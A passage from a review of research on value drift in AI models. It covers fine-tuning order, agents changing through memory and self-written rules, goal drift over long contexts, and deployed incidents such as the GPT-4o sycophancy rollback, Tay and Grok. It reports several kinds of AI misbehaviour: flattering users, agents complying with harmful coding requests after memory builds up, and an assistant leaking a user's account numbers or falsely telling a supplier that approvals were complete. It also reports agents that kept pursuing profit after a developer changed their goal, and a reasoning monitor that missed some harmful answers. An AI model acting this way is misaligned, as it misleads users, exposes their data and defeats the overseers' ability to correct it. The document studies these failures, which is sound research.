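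The theory covers only SFT and assumes that the way examples influence one another stays fairly stable during training. The researchers couldn't measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so the experiments test only the theory's predictions about behaviour.

### When later training covers another subject

Most of these experiments trained against the earlier behaviour. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested training that didn't address the earlier value. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals, then fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general helpfulness examples and another on 5,000 coding examples. An AI judge scored the models' answers to 30 English questions involving animals.

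| Later training | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| SFT on helpfulness | 35.7% |
| SFT on coding | 65.2% |
| GRPO on helpfulness | 15.4% |
| GRPO on coding | 30.3% |

One question came from a farmer considering a cull of wild horses. The model fine-tuned on helpfulness gave advice about culling, fencing, permits and costs, and scored zero. The model fine-tuned on coding also described culling as effective, but it discussed humane treatment, fertility control and relocation, and got full marks. Neither dataset trained the model against compassion. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training did more damage than coding training did because it shares more internal representations with moral advice, but they didn't measure those representations.

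The results for SFT fit that explanation better than those for GRPO, where coding training also halved the score. The two GRPO runs used different reward models, so the difference in their results may not come from the subject alone. The helpfulness dataset also contains errors and poor answers. After SFT on it, the model's score on the benchmark's control questions fell from 56% to 22%, so part of the apparent loss of compassion may be a general loss of quality.

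The paper's wider claim about moral reasoning is less reliable. On 67 English questions about moral uncertainty, the model fine-tuned on coding outscored the one fine-tuned on helpfulness by 25.5 percentage points in one run but only 2.8 in another. The compassion gap was much more stable, at about 30 points in one run and 32 in another.

### When a new instruction conflicts with training

Companies often change a model's behaviour with instructions instead of new training. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) measured how often trained behaviour persists despite such instructions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to decide whether to remove or allow 500 medical claims and 500 social media posts. They then gave the models a more permissive or a stricter policy and measured what share of the decisions that should have been open to change stayed the same. They call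 this share "alignment inertia".

The models kept between 20% and 49% of their decisions under the permissive policies, and between 33% and 90% under the strict ones. These figures overstate resistance, because they include cases where the new policy required the same decision as before. The highest figure, 89.8%, was for Llama under the strict medical policy, where many of the claims it continued to allow were true and allowed by the policy. But Llama did resist that policy, because it also continued to allow 83% of the false claims and 84% of the partly true ones that it had previously allowed, which the policy required it to remove. For social media posts, Llama kept 52% of its decisions under the strict policy overall, but only 25% for hate speech and 12.5% for offensive posts.

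The same problem affects the finding that fine-tuning made models more resistant. Barreto and colleagues fine-tuned both models on examples of the new policies using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Measured resistance rose in six of eight cases. Three of those six had only about 500 training examples instead of the planned 1,500. In another, 99 of the 127 decisions counted were about posts that were neither hateful nor offensive. The training examples had labelled such posts as allowed, so the model was following its new training when it continued to allow them.

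### Why different stages seem to win

The conflicting headlines mostly describe different conditions. The later data in these experiments varied greatly in size and in how directly it opposed what the model had learned:

| Experiment | Earlier fine-tuning | Later training | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, party questions | 2,500 examples | SFT on 2,500 balanced examples | The later mixture replaced the old leaning |
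| Liu and colleagues, party questions | 2,500 examples | DPO on 2,500 balanced pairs | The old leaning remained |
| Bhatia and colleagues, ordinary pairs | 256,000 examples | DPO on 61,000 pairs with little contrast | Stances changed modestly |
| Bhatia and colleagues, synthetic pairs | 256,000 examples | DPO on 9,453 pairs with high contrast | Some stances reversed |
| Ji and colleagues, safety | 1,000–10,000 safe examples | SFT on 100–2,000 unsafe examples | Safety fell quickly, then levelled off near its original level |

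The latest training tends to replace earlier values when it supplies example answers that directly contradict the old ones, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has a fixed target. Values from the first fine-tuning tend to persist when later preference data is balanced or contains little disagreement about values, or when the model no longer produces the answers that later training would reward. High contrast between preferred and rejected answers can outweigh a large difference in the amount of data, at least with direct preference optimization (DPO).

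Pretraining seems to have more influence than fine-tuning when later examples push a model back towards its behaviour before fine-tuning. In the safety experiments, the unsafe examples pushed the model towards its original behaviour, so we can't tell from the first fall how much was due to the latest data and how much to a pull towards pretraining. The slowdown near the baseline is better evidence for pretraining's influence. However, Huang and colleagues' relearning results show that a model can return to its old scores without returning to its old state.

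All the models trained in these experiments had between 0.5 and 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Rebound increased with model size and might keep increasing beyond 7 billion parameters, the largest size tested in that comparison. Bhatia and colleagues cite a later post by Engels and colleagues, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, as a sign that SFT is also important for safety in a commercial model.

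The tests are also narrow. Liu and colleagues' agreement scores come from multiple-choice opinion questions, and a model that selects a party's answer may not act on it when giving advice. AI judges produced many of the other scores. Bhatia and colleagues checked theirs by having a second model classify 25,000 answers, and its labels matched the first model's 93% of the time. Seawell and colleagues used only one small judge, so any bias it has toward longer or more cautious answers could affect every comparison.

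For the company whose assistant corrects users, the form of the feedback could matter as much as its content. If the company fine-tunes the assistant on its highest-rated answers, and most of those agree with the user, the assistant could lose the habit of correcting people in one round. Training on preference pairs would do less harm if both answers corrected the user, but pairs that favoured agreement over correction could still remove the habit.

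## Agent experiments: drift through memory and experience after training

The training experiments all changed a model's parameters, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its context, the text it receives with each request. Its values may therefore drift even after training stops. If the context includes a record of what the agent did earlier and how well it went, the record works like a set of example answers, which language models readily imitate without being trained on them.

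Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, describe the resulting loop:

1. The agent starts with an empty history.
2. It receives a prompt that combines the current task with its history.
3. It chooses an action, such as following a rule or breaking it.
4. The environment returns an outcome and a reward.
5. The software adds the action, outcome and reward to the history, and the loop goes back to step 2.

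Suppose the assistant that corrects users keeps notes in this way. It lets a small mistake pass, and the user gives it five stars. The next prompt contains that episode, which makes the assistant a little more likely to let another mistake pass. If it does, a second episode is added to the notes. Its parameters never change, and deleting the notes would restore its original behaviour.

The loop has an effect only if agents act on what they store. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) reports experiments that altered the stored experience of four self-evolving agents with fixed parameters. As the title indicates, the agents didn't always use that experience faithfully.

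### A trained habit of using a tool

In the first experiment by Han and colleagues, models could solve a problem by running Python code for 0.7 units or by reasoning alone for 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use Python. The DPO version learned from pairs of answers in which the preferred one used Python. The GRPO version earned 1 point for a right answer and 0.5 for using Python. Each model then solved up to five easy problems, with the results added to its context, before the researchers tested it on 157 hard ones.

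| Model | Tool use, no easy problems first | Tool use, after five | Accuracy, no easy problems first | Accuracy, after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

A right answer to an easy problem yields a net 1.0 units without the tool and 0.5 with it. The models, including the two versions that had just been trained to do the opposite, learned to favor answering without the tool and carried this over to hard problems.

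The fall in tool use is large and clear, but the accuracy figures are less certain. With 157 problems, each figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Han and colleagues conclude that the trained models ended up worse than the untrained one, but the gaps after five easy problems were only 1.3 and 5.1 points.

The figures also show no tipping point. Tool use by the GRPO version fell from 57% to 41%, 32%, 27%, 22% and 17%, with the largest drop after the first easy problem and smaller ones after that. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, cites this work as evidence that alignment can look manageable until it suddenly collapses, which is a stronger claim than this experiment supports.

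Dropping a tool may also be a sensible way to increase net reward. The prompt instructed the models to maximise reward and to draw at least one lesson from their past results. If a right answer to a hard problem earns 5 units, the GRPO version's average net reward fell from about 2.47 to 1.97, because it lost more reward through wrong answers than it gained by using the tool less. However, the sample prompt in the paper's appendix offers only 1.2 units for a hard geometry problem. With that reward, the average net reward would have risen slightly, from 0.22 to 0.26, so using the tool less was reasonable if the prompt's figure was taken as accurate.

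In either case the tool was only a means of getting right answers. The experiment is good evidence that a few recent examples can outweigh a trained habit, and that models can apply a lesson from easy cases to hard ones where it may not hold. Because nobody had asked the models to keep using the tool when it wasn't worth using, the results are weak evidence about honesty or safety.

### A trained preference in a group game

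The second experiment put eight copies of Qwen3-8B in a game that lasted three rounds. In each round, every agent chose whether to "collude", and its capital then grew or shrank depending on how many others had done the same. According to the prompts, the payoffs with a threshold of four colluders were:

| Number of other agents who collude | Agent colludes | Agent abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | ×0.8 | ×1.0 |
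| Exactly 3 | ×1.2 | ×1.0 |
| 4 or more | ×1.2 | ×1.2 |

After each round, all the agents saw one another's choices and the result. Han and colleagues had trained some versions to abstain from colluding, and this worked at first. With a threshold of four, DPO reduced collusion from 76.8% to 57.1% and GRPO reduced it to 35.7%, but collusion rebounded over the later rounds. In one game between GRPO-trained agents, five of the eight colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When the threshold was six or eight, early attempts to collude failed and collusion usually fell, often almost to zero.

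The first round matters because all the agents use its result as evidence. If each agent colluded independently with a probability of 77%, at least four of the eight would collude in 98% of games. At 36%, this would happen in about 31% of games, and the agents in those games would see collusion succeed. Training therefore made a first success less common but didn't prevent the other agents from colluding after one. Changing the ratio of possible gain to possible loss had less effect than changing the threshold. The sample was small. The three starting percentages correspond to 43, 32 and 20 out of 56 decisions, the total that seven games of eight agents would give.

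Most people would call what these agents did cooperation, so the name "collusion" is misleading. In the sample prompt, each agent chooses whether to invest its $1 million in a shared public pool or keep the money. A successful investment makes all eight agents richer, and the prompt includes no victim. The agents lost a preference that training had given them, but they had little reason to treat investing as wrong.

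A third experiment gave a more encouraging result. Two groups of agents with opposite aims, such as bar owners and residents negotiating a noise limit, bargained for six rounds. The untrained Qwen model and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly made proposals that went against their own side or left the figure unchanged. A version trained with DPO to stay in its role made few such proposals throughout, possibly because the prompts also described the role and so the instructions reinforced the training, whereas in the investment game only the training favoured abstaining.

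### When memory weakens refusals

Refusing to write harmful code is closer to a real commitment than tool use. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this refusal in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and wrote notes summarising the strategies that had worked. It refused 99.4% of harmful requests without the notes in its context and 54.4% with them. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so fewer than half of the requests it stopped refusing succeeded.

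The bug-fixing work had nothing to do with harmful requests, so this resembles the silent feedback described earlier, except that the agent's notes changed instead of its parameters. Shao and colleagues then told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently. The refusal rate rose to 66.9%, recovering about a quarter of the loss.

They also found a sudden change in a simulated customer-service agent. The agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60, its score on the safety tests had collapsed. This result fits the idea of a tipping point better than the tool experiment does, but it comes from one simulated history with ten test questions at each check.

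An agent can also become less safe when neither its parameters nor its memory changes. Shao and colleagues used software to search for the best way to organise a model's work on programming tasks. The resulting workflow generates three answers and selects the best. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. If three independent answers each refuse 36.3% of the time, all three will refuse in only 4.8% of cases, which is close to the observed rate. In the other cases, a selector that prefers detailed answers will usually pick one that complies.

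### Updates that outlast their task

In these experiments it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from the agent's own updates. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, tried to isolate it with a personal assistant that worked on the emails, calendar, health records and bank details of a fictional user. The assistant's parameters stayed fixed, but each version could change one of three things:

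- its controller files, which hold standing instructions that it always reads;
- its memory, including what it keeps, retrieves and condenses;
- its tools and skills, which are procedures it can reuse.

The benchmark has 48 sequences of ten tasks each. In the first five tasks, the assistant does ordinary work and may update itself. In the last five, it can no longer update itself, and the researchers test whether it protects privacy, keeps information in its proper context, asks for authorisation and avoids inventing facts.

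The design separates drift from attack in several ways. The user could make requests and give feedback but couldn't edit the assistant's files, and none of the ordinary tasks included an instruction to weaken a safeguard. The assistant found out whether it had completed a task, but never whether it had acted safely. A second assistant, identical except that it couldn't update itself, took the same tests. When only the updating assistant failed, an AI judge assessed whether an earlier update had caused the failure.

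In one sequence, an assistant handling insurance forms wrote itself a permanent instruction to include membership and group numbers in all such paperwork. Later it drafted a message telling a friend that the user might be late for dinner, and included the user's insurance and bank account numbers. The assistant without updates left them out. But the user had asked for those details, so the first assistant failed by not questioning an unwise request. In another sequence, an assistant recorded that it should assume the standard limits applied when a task needed approval. It then told a supplier that internal approvals were complete.

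On the selected tests, the updating assistants failed in 316 of 720 cases (43.9%), and the others in none. They also completed more tasks, 47.2% against 35.7%. The others had no failures because Das and colleagues kept tests that the assistant without updates passed, and rewrote them up to five times to find cases where only the updating one failed. Across all the versions they tried, the updating assistants failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the others in 833 (24.3%).

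The difference of 8 percentage points is a better estimate of the effect of self-updating than the 44 points from the selected tests. It may still overstate the effect in ordinary use, since the search steered the wording towards failures of this kind. The comparison also covers all of an assistant's updates together, so it can't establish which one caused a given failure.

Changes to tools and skills were the riskiest, with failures in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for controller files and 37.1% for memory. One assistant wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. Such an error repeats every time the tool runs, and the assistant's reasoning may look harmless. A monitor that read the reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5, caught 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90%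 of the harmful answers that came from changes to controller files or memory, but only 55% of those that came from changes to tools and skills.

### Keeping a goal over a long record

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether an agent keeps a goal that its instructions state plainly. They had agents manage a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions at the start of the context, told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the companies' carbon emissions. No share served both goals. The agents then received news items and emails that favoured the other goal but did not order them to change.

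The researchers compared each agent's investments under pressure with those it made without pressure. If an agent normally put 80% of its available money into shares that suited its goal, and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Adding that this was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore the other one greatly reduced drift in all four models tested.

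In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell all the shares it had bought for profit. Every model failed to sell such shares more often than it bought the wrong ones.

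To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random text. The more of these replies the context contained, the more the agents failed to act on their goal. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, as the loop of memory and reward would require. Most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

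### Inheriting another agent's drift

Newer models drift much less on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, the models showed no drift over 30 steps of pressure.

This resistance often failed when a model took over from a weaker one. The researchers gave each newer model the record of one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had it continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering generally recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and in a longer test with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

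The score makes some of this drift look worse than it was. Menon and colleagues measured what the portfolio contained, using

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right shares − money in the wrong shares) / total money

Suppose a model inherits $30 million in the wrong shares and puts $10 million of new money into the right ones. It scores 0.75 even though it bought none of the wrong shares itself. Many models in the longer test did roughly this, investing new money correctly but keeping the old shares. The instructions required them to use the whole budget, including shares already held. When the researchers left out that explicit requirement in another test, GPT-5-mini drifted too, so uncertainty about the task explains part of the effect.

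An agent's history can preserve a goal as well as erode it. Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt midway through a run to change the goal from profit to emissions, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The agents' own history stopped the developer's legitimate change from taking effect.

The value of resisting drift also depends on the instruction. In a second setting, a hospital emergency queue, the prompt told agents to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pressed them to treat the sickest first. Most newer models returned to the assigned order even after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. This earned them good scores on goal drift, although many people would want them to question the rule.

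Values learned in training can also lead an agent to break its instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in random order and an instruction to put one value ahead of another. The code contained comments in favour of the other value. When the instruction put speed ahead of security, GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. It hardly ever broke the opposite instruction. Trained values don't always hold, however. Similar pressure led Grok Code Fast 1 to abandon an instruction to protect privacy. A commitment written only in a prompt is therefore safer when it agrees with what the model learned in training.

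Agents can stop following an instruction even when nobody argues against it. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes agents that resumed an earlier task and no longer followed a safety constraint set before the interruption. The failure occurred in seven models and reached 11.5% with GPT-5.5, a newer model than any in the goal-drift tests. Restoring the constraint and checking each action before it ran eliminated the observed failures with that model.

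### Simulated drift over months

These experiments cover dozens of steps, while companies may run agents for months. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) covers that longer scale, but with 847 simulated workflows rather than measurements of working agents. Rath modelled the workflows on the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude 3 systems and used synthetic labels for correct answers. In the simulations, task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6% among agents that drifted, and nearly half of agents showed changes in meaning or intent by 600 interactions.

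The paper's wording makes it easy to miss that the data are simulated. The abstract and methods describe a simulation, but the limitations section refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and to observation windows of up to 18 months. Those months are simulated. Because a simulation can produce as many cases as its author wants, the very small p-values show only that two groups differ within the model.

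The comparison is also partly circular. Rath sorts the simulated systems with a stability index that combines 12 measures, including how often a person has to step in and how often the agents agree. Rath then reports that low-scoring systems need more human intervention and have more conflicts between agents, but the index already counts these things in the score. The claim that three remedies together cut drift by 81.5% rests on the same simulation. The index might be a useful list of things to monitor, but estimating how often agents drift over months would require dated logs from agents doing real work.

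## Deployed systems: what incidents and repeated measurements show

Developers seldom publish their dated records of how deployed models change. A partial exception is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI published two explanations of what had gone wrong, and its employees later told reporters more. These accounts describe how user ratings apparently helped weaken one of the model's commitments.

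### How the GPT-4o update went wrong

The second and longer explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company updates ChatGPT, which had received five major updates since GPT-4o's launch a year earlier. For each update, developers test many small changes to the training process separately and then combine them in a single model. That model goes through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, where its answers are scored by several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to OpenAI's written standard (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. The weight of each signal determines which behaviour training favours when the signals conflict.

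The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but an example with invented numbers can show how changes that pass separate tests could fail together. Suppose a plain correction gets 0.30 more reward than a flattering answer. The new reward based on ratings reduces that lead by 0.20, and another change reduces it by 0.15. Either change alone leaves the correction ahead. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.05, and reinforcement learning starts to favour it.

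OpenAI had four kinds of checks before release, and none of them stopped the update:

| Check | What it covered | Why the update passed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality | Results looked good, but no release test tracked flattery |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Flattery wasn't grounds for blocking a release |
| A/B test on a small group of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the new version |
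| Conversations with expert testers | How the model came across | Some testers had doubts, but OpenAI released it anyway |

The A/B test of the new version against the old one was weak evidence that the model had kept its commitments, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just used as a reward signal. If users liked flattery, both the training and the test would favour it.

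Accounts of the testers' doubts differ. OpenAI wrote that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off but were more concerned about tone and style, and hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation. Three employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy before its release. If so, OpenAI overruled a fairly specific warning. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI said it released the version because test users responded positively, and later called that decision wrong.

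The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and complaints that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI established

OpenAI could establish from its own records that the update included the new ratings reward, that no release test tracked sycophancy, and that it had released the model despite some testers' doubts. It was less certain about the cause, calling its explanation an "early assessment" and writing that each change "may have played a part". In neither of its explanations did OpenAI report retraining the model without the ratings reward, which would have directly tested whether that reward contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that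 OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

It is also unclear how new this use of ratings was. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) blogged about OpenAI's second explanation under the same title, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, and was surprised that the company apparently hadn't used ratings this way before. But OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an existing part of how the company teaches models to apply its principles. The new part may have been the form of the reward or its weight.

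According to that first explanation, the cause was too much focus on "short-term feedback". This problem differs from recency weighting. Someone who gives an answer a thumbs-up straight away may regret following its advice a month later, and the original rating won't reflect that regret however much weight the developer gives it.

The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI had a written commitment that its release process didn't enforce. The company chose the new reward, but the flattery that apparently resulted was unintended, which fits the definition of value drift. However, it released the model deliberately, and if the employees' account is right, some staff knew about the problem.

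OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, and planned an optional early testing phase for some. The new tests address sycophancy, while blocking releases on testers' judgement could also catch faults that nobody has a test for. A sycophancy test was feasible before the incident, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

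### Flattery after the rollback

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the earlier version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. The company didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's improvements in maths, science and coding. A developer who compares each update only with the one before it can miss gradual change like this, because the comparison version has already drifted.

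*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5, in the ChatGPT interface. Another AI model played a trusting user in 14 conversations of 20 turns with each, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and signs of mania. Two research assistants graded every reply, giving more weight to stronger instances of a behaviour. The average score per turn fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5 for flattery, and from 3.57 to 1.06 for reinforcing delusions. The two graders' flattery scores were only weakly correlated (0.21), so the size of that improvement is uncertain. GPT-5 still flattered the user more often than it challenged them.

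Other companies' models flatter users too. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 54 models from eight companies 60 standard messages from people leaning towards one side of a decision. Every model, on average, gave more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Among models released since 2024, newer ones flattered users only slightly more, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.136). This is evidence against a rapid, industry-wide increase, but the study didn't track individual products and would probably have missed an update that lasted only a few days.

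The evidence on whether people want more flattery is mixed. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with 1,500 people, participants rated a chatbot instructed to be more supportive 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale than the ordinary version, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. But The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes experiments with 2,405 people, led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky and published in Science, in which participants consistently preferred flattering models. The team also found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

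Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with a more flattering one, mostly on economic decisions, while Cheng and Jurafsky's team compared flattering answers with non-flattering ones about personal conflicts. People may like some flattery but tire of more. If so, training on user ratings would make a blunt model more flattering, but not extremely so. Its commitment to correcting mistakes could still weaken, because people may prefer more agreement than that commitment allows.

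User reactions influenced ChatGPT again later in 2025, this time through management decisions. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, some users complained that it was colder, and OpenAI quickly made GPT-4o available again to paying customers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. By November, users could choose a personality, such as "friendly" or "candid". OpenAI's leaders chose these personality changes openly, so they were closer to a revision than to drift.

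### Measuring the same product repeatedly

Incidents become known when users notice them, but regular measurements can also detect changes that few people notice. In an early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,506 questions from public opinion polls. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them in March and only 22.1% in June, often replying that it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27% of its opinions changed. Running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of its answers in March and 7.0% in June, so random variation explains only a small part of the difference.

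Another result was a sharp fall in GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers. Many readers took this as evidence that the model had become less capable, but Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in behaviour isn't necessarily a loss of ability. The first version of the paper that reported this fall had tested only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor added composite numbers, they found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite".

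The paper's later version used 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about the same as guessing. This doesn't refute the objection. The June model had mostly stopped writing out its reasoning, although the prompt asked it to, and its average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to 4. Narayanan and Kapoor's test also excluded composites with small factors, which are the easiest to recognise, and this may be why the March model did worse in their test.

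GPT-4's measured coding score fell between March and June even though its code improved. The share of its programs that ran and passed their tests as submitted dropped from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June model had begun adding formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% of the March ones.

This objection matters less for values than for skills, since a model can lose a commitment while keeping the ability to act on it. Measurements of values could still have the same problem as the coding example, because a change in the format or length of a model's answers could make its position appear to have changed.

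Later studies found that models' political answers changed between versions. Euronews (2025) reports that researchers in China gave several ChatGPT models a 62-question political test more than 3,000 times each. The answers remained "libertarian left" overall but moved significantly to the right over time.

An average can also hide a change in how a model treats different people. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used simulated users who revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk before asking about a political topic. xAI's chatbot Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to suit both liberal and conservative users, whereas Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. Grok's average position stayed the same, so a single political score for each version would not have shown the change.

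### Changes under an unchanged name

A model's behaviour can change without a new version number to alert outsiders. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a model's bias in moral judgements halved over seven weeks, while a related component stayed the same to three decimal places. The model's recorded name hadn't changed, and the researchers couldn't identify the cause. For comparison, when they gave Claude models identical prompts two to four weeks apart, the answers agreed 97.5% to 98.8% of the time.

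Kirgis and colleagues found a larger change in the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI provides for programmers to test ChatGPT's behaviour. In August 2025, an earlier benchmark recorded about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour from this version. When the researchers repeated the test in October with the same opening prompts, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar margin. GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, so a difference in testing probably doesn't explain the reversal.

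According to OpenAI's documentation, this name always refers to the version of GPT-5 currently used in ChatGPT, so some change was to be expected. Researchers can't tell from the name alone when OpenAI replaced the model or how the new one differs. Results from the programming interface also may not apply to ChatGPT. GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour was 12.70 per turn through the interface and 7.40 in ChatGPT.

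### Tay and Grok

Deliberate manipulation, as well as ordinary ratings, can suddenly change a deployed system. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from its conversations. Within a day, users got it to post racist messages, partly by telling it to repeat their words, and Microsoft took it offline. Those users were trying to corrupt the system, whereas someone who gave a flattering ChatGPT answer a thumbs-up was probably just showing that they liked it.

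In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, including praise of Hitler. xAI blamed instructions it had added to the system around the model, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The company removed the instructions without retraining the model. Users' posts influenced Grok's replies through the developer's instructions, not by gradually changing the model's parameters.

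### Why outsiders can rarely identify the cause

A user who noticed less flattery in ChatGPT on Monday 28 April 2025 couldn't have told whether the cause was Sunday night's change to the system prompt or the rollback that had just begun. The same is true of most changes in a deployed product. Timoneda notes that a political answer can depend on training, a system prompt, a classifier that blocks some requests, or a filter that edits the answer before the user sees it. Developers disclose only part of this information.

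Frequent measurement helps show when a system changed, but not why. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers daily and monthly. It lists budgets, engineering constraints and legal pressure as possible reasons for updates, but deliberately studies only how the answers changed.

Outsiders can narrow down why a model's behavior changed if the developer keeps old versions available and publishes its system prompts. If an old version still behaves as it used to under the current prompt, the prompt alone probably didn't cause the change. To find out whether user ratings caused it, someone would have to retrain the model without them, which usually only the developer can do. Even if the ratings turned out to be the cause, only the company's own records could show whether the developer had wanted the change.

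## Group experiments: how a local consensus replaces an earlier norm

Unlike ChatGPT, which got feedback from its users, members of a group get feedback from one another. Newcomers learn the group's standards from people who learned them the same way. Psychologists have studied this since the 1930s, often by planting a norm in a group so that they know its origin and can measure how long it lasts.

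In 1935, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published experiments based on an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a completely dark room seems to move. People differ widely in how far they think it moves. Those who judged the distance alone each settled on their own range. When they then gave their estimates aloud in a group, their ranges converged. People who had started in a group kept its range when they later judged alone.

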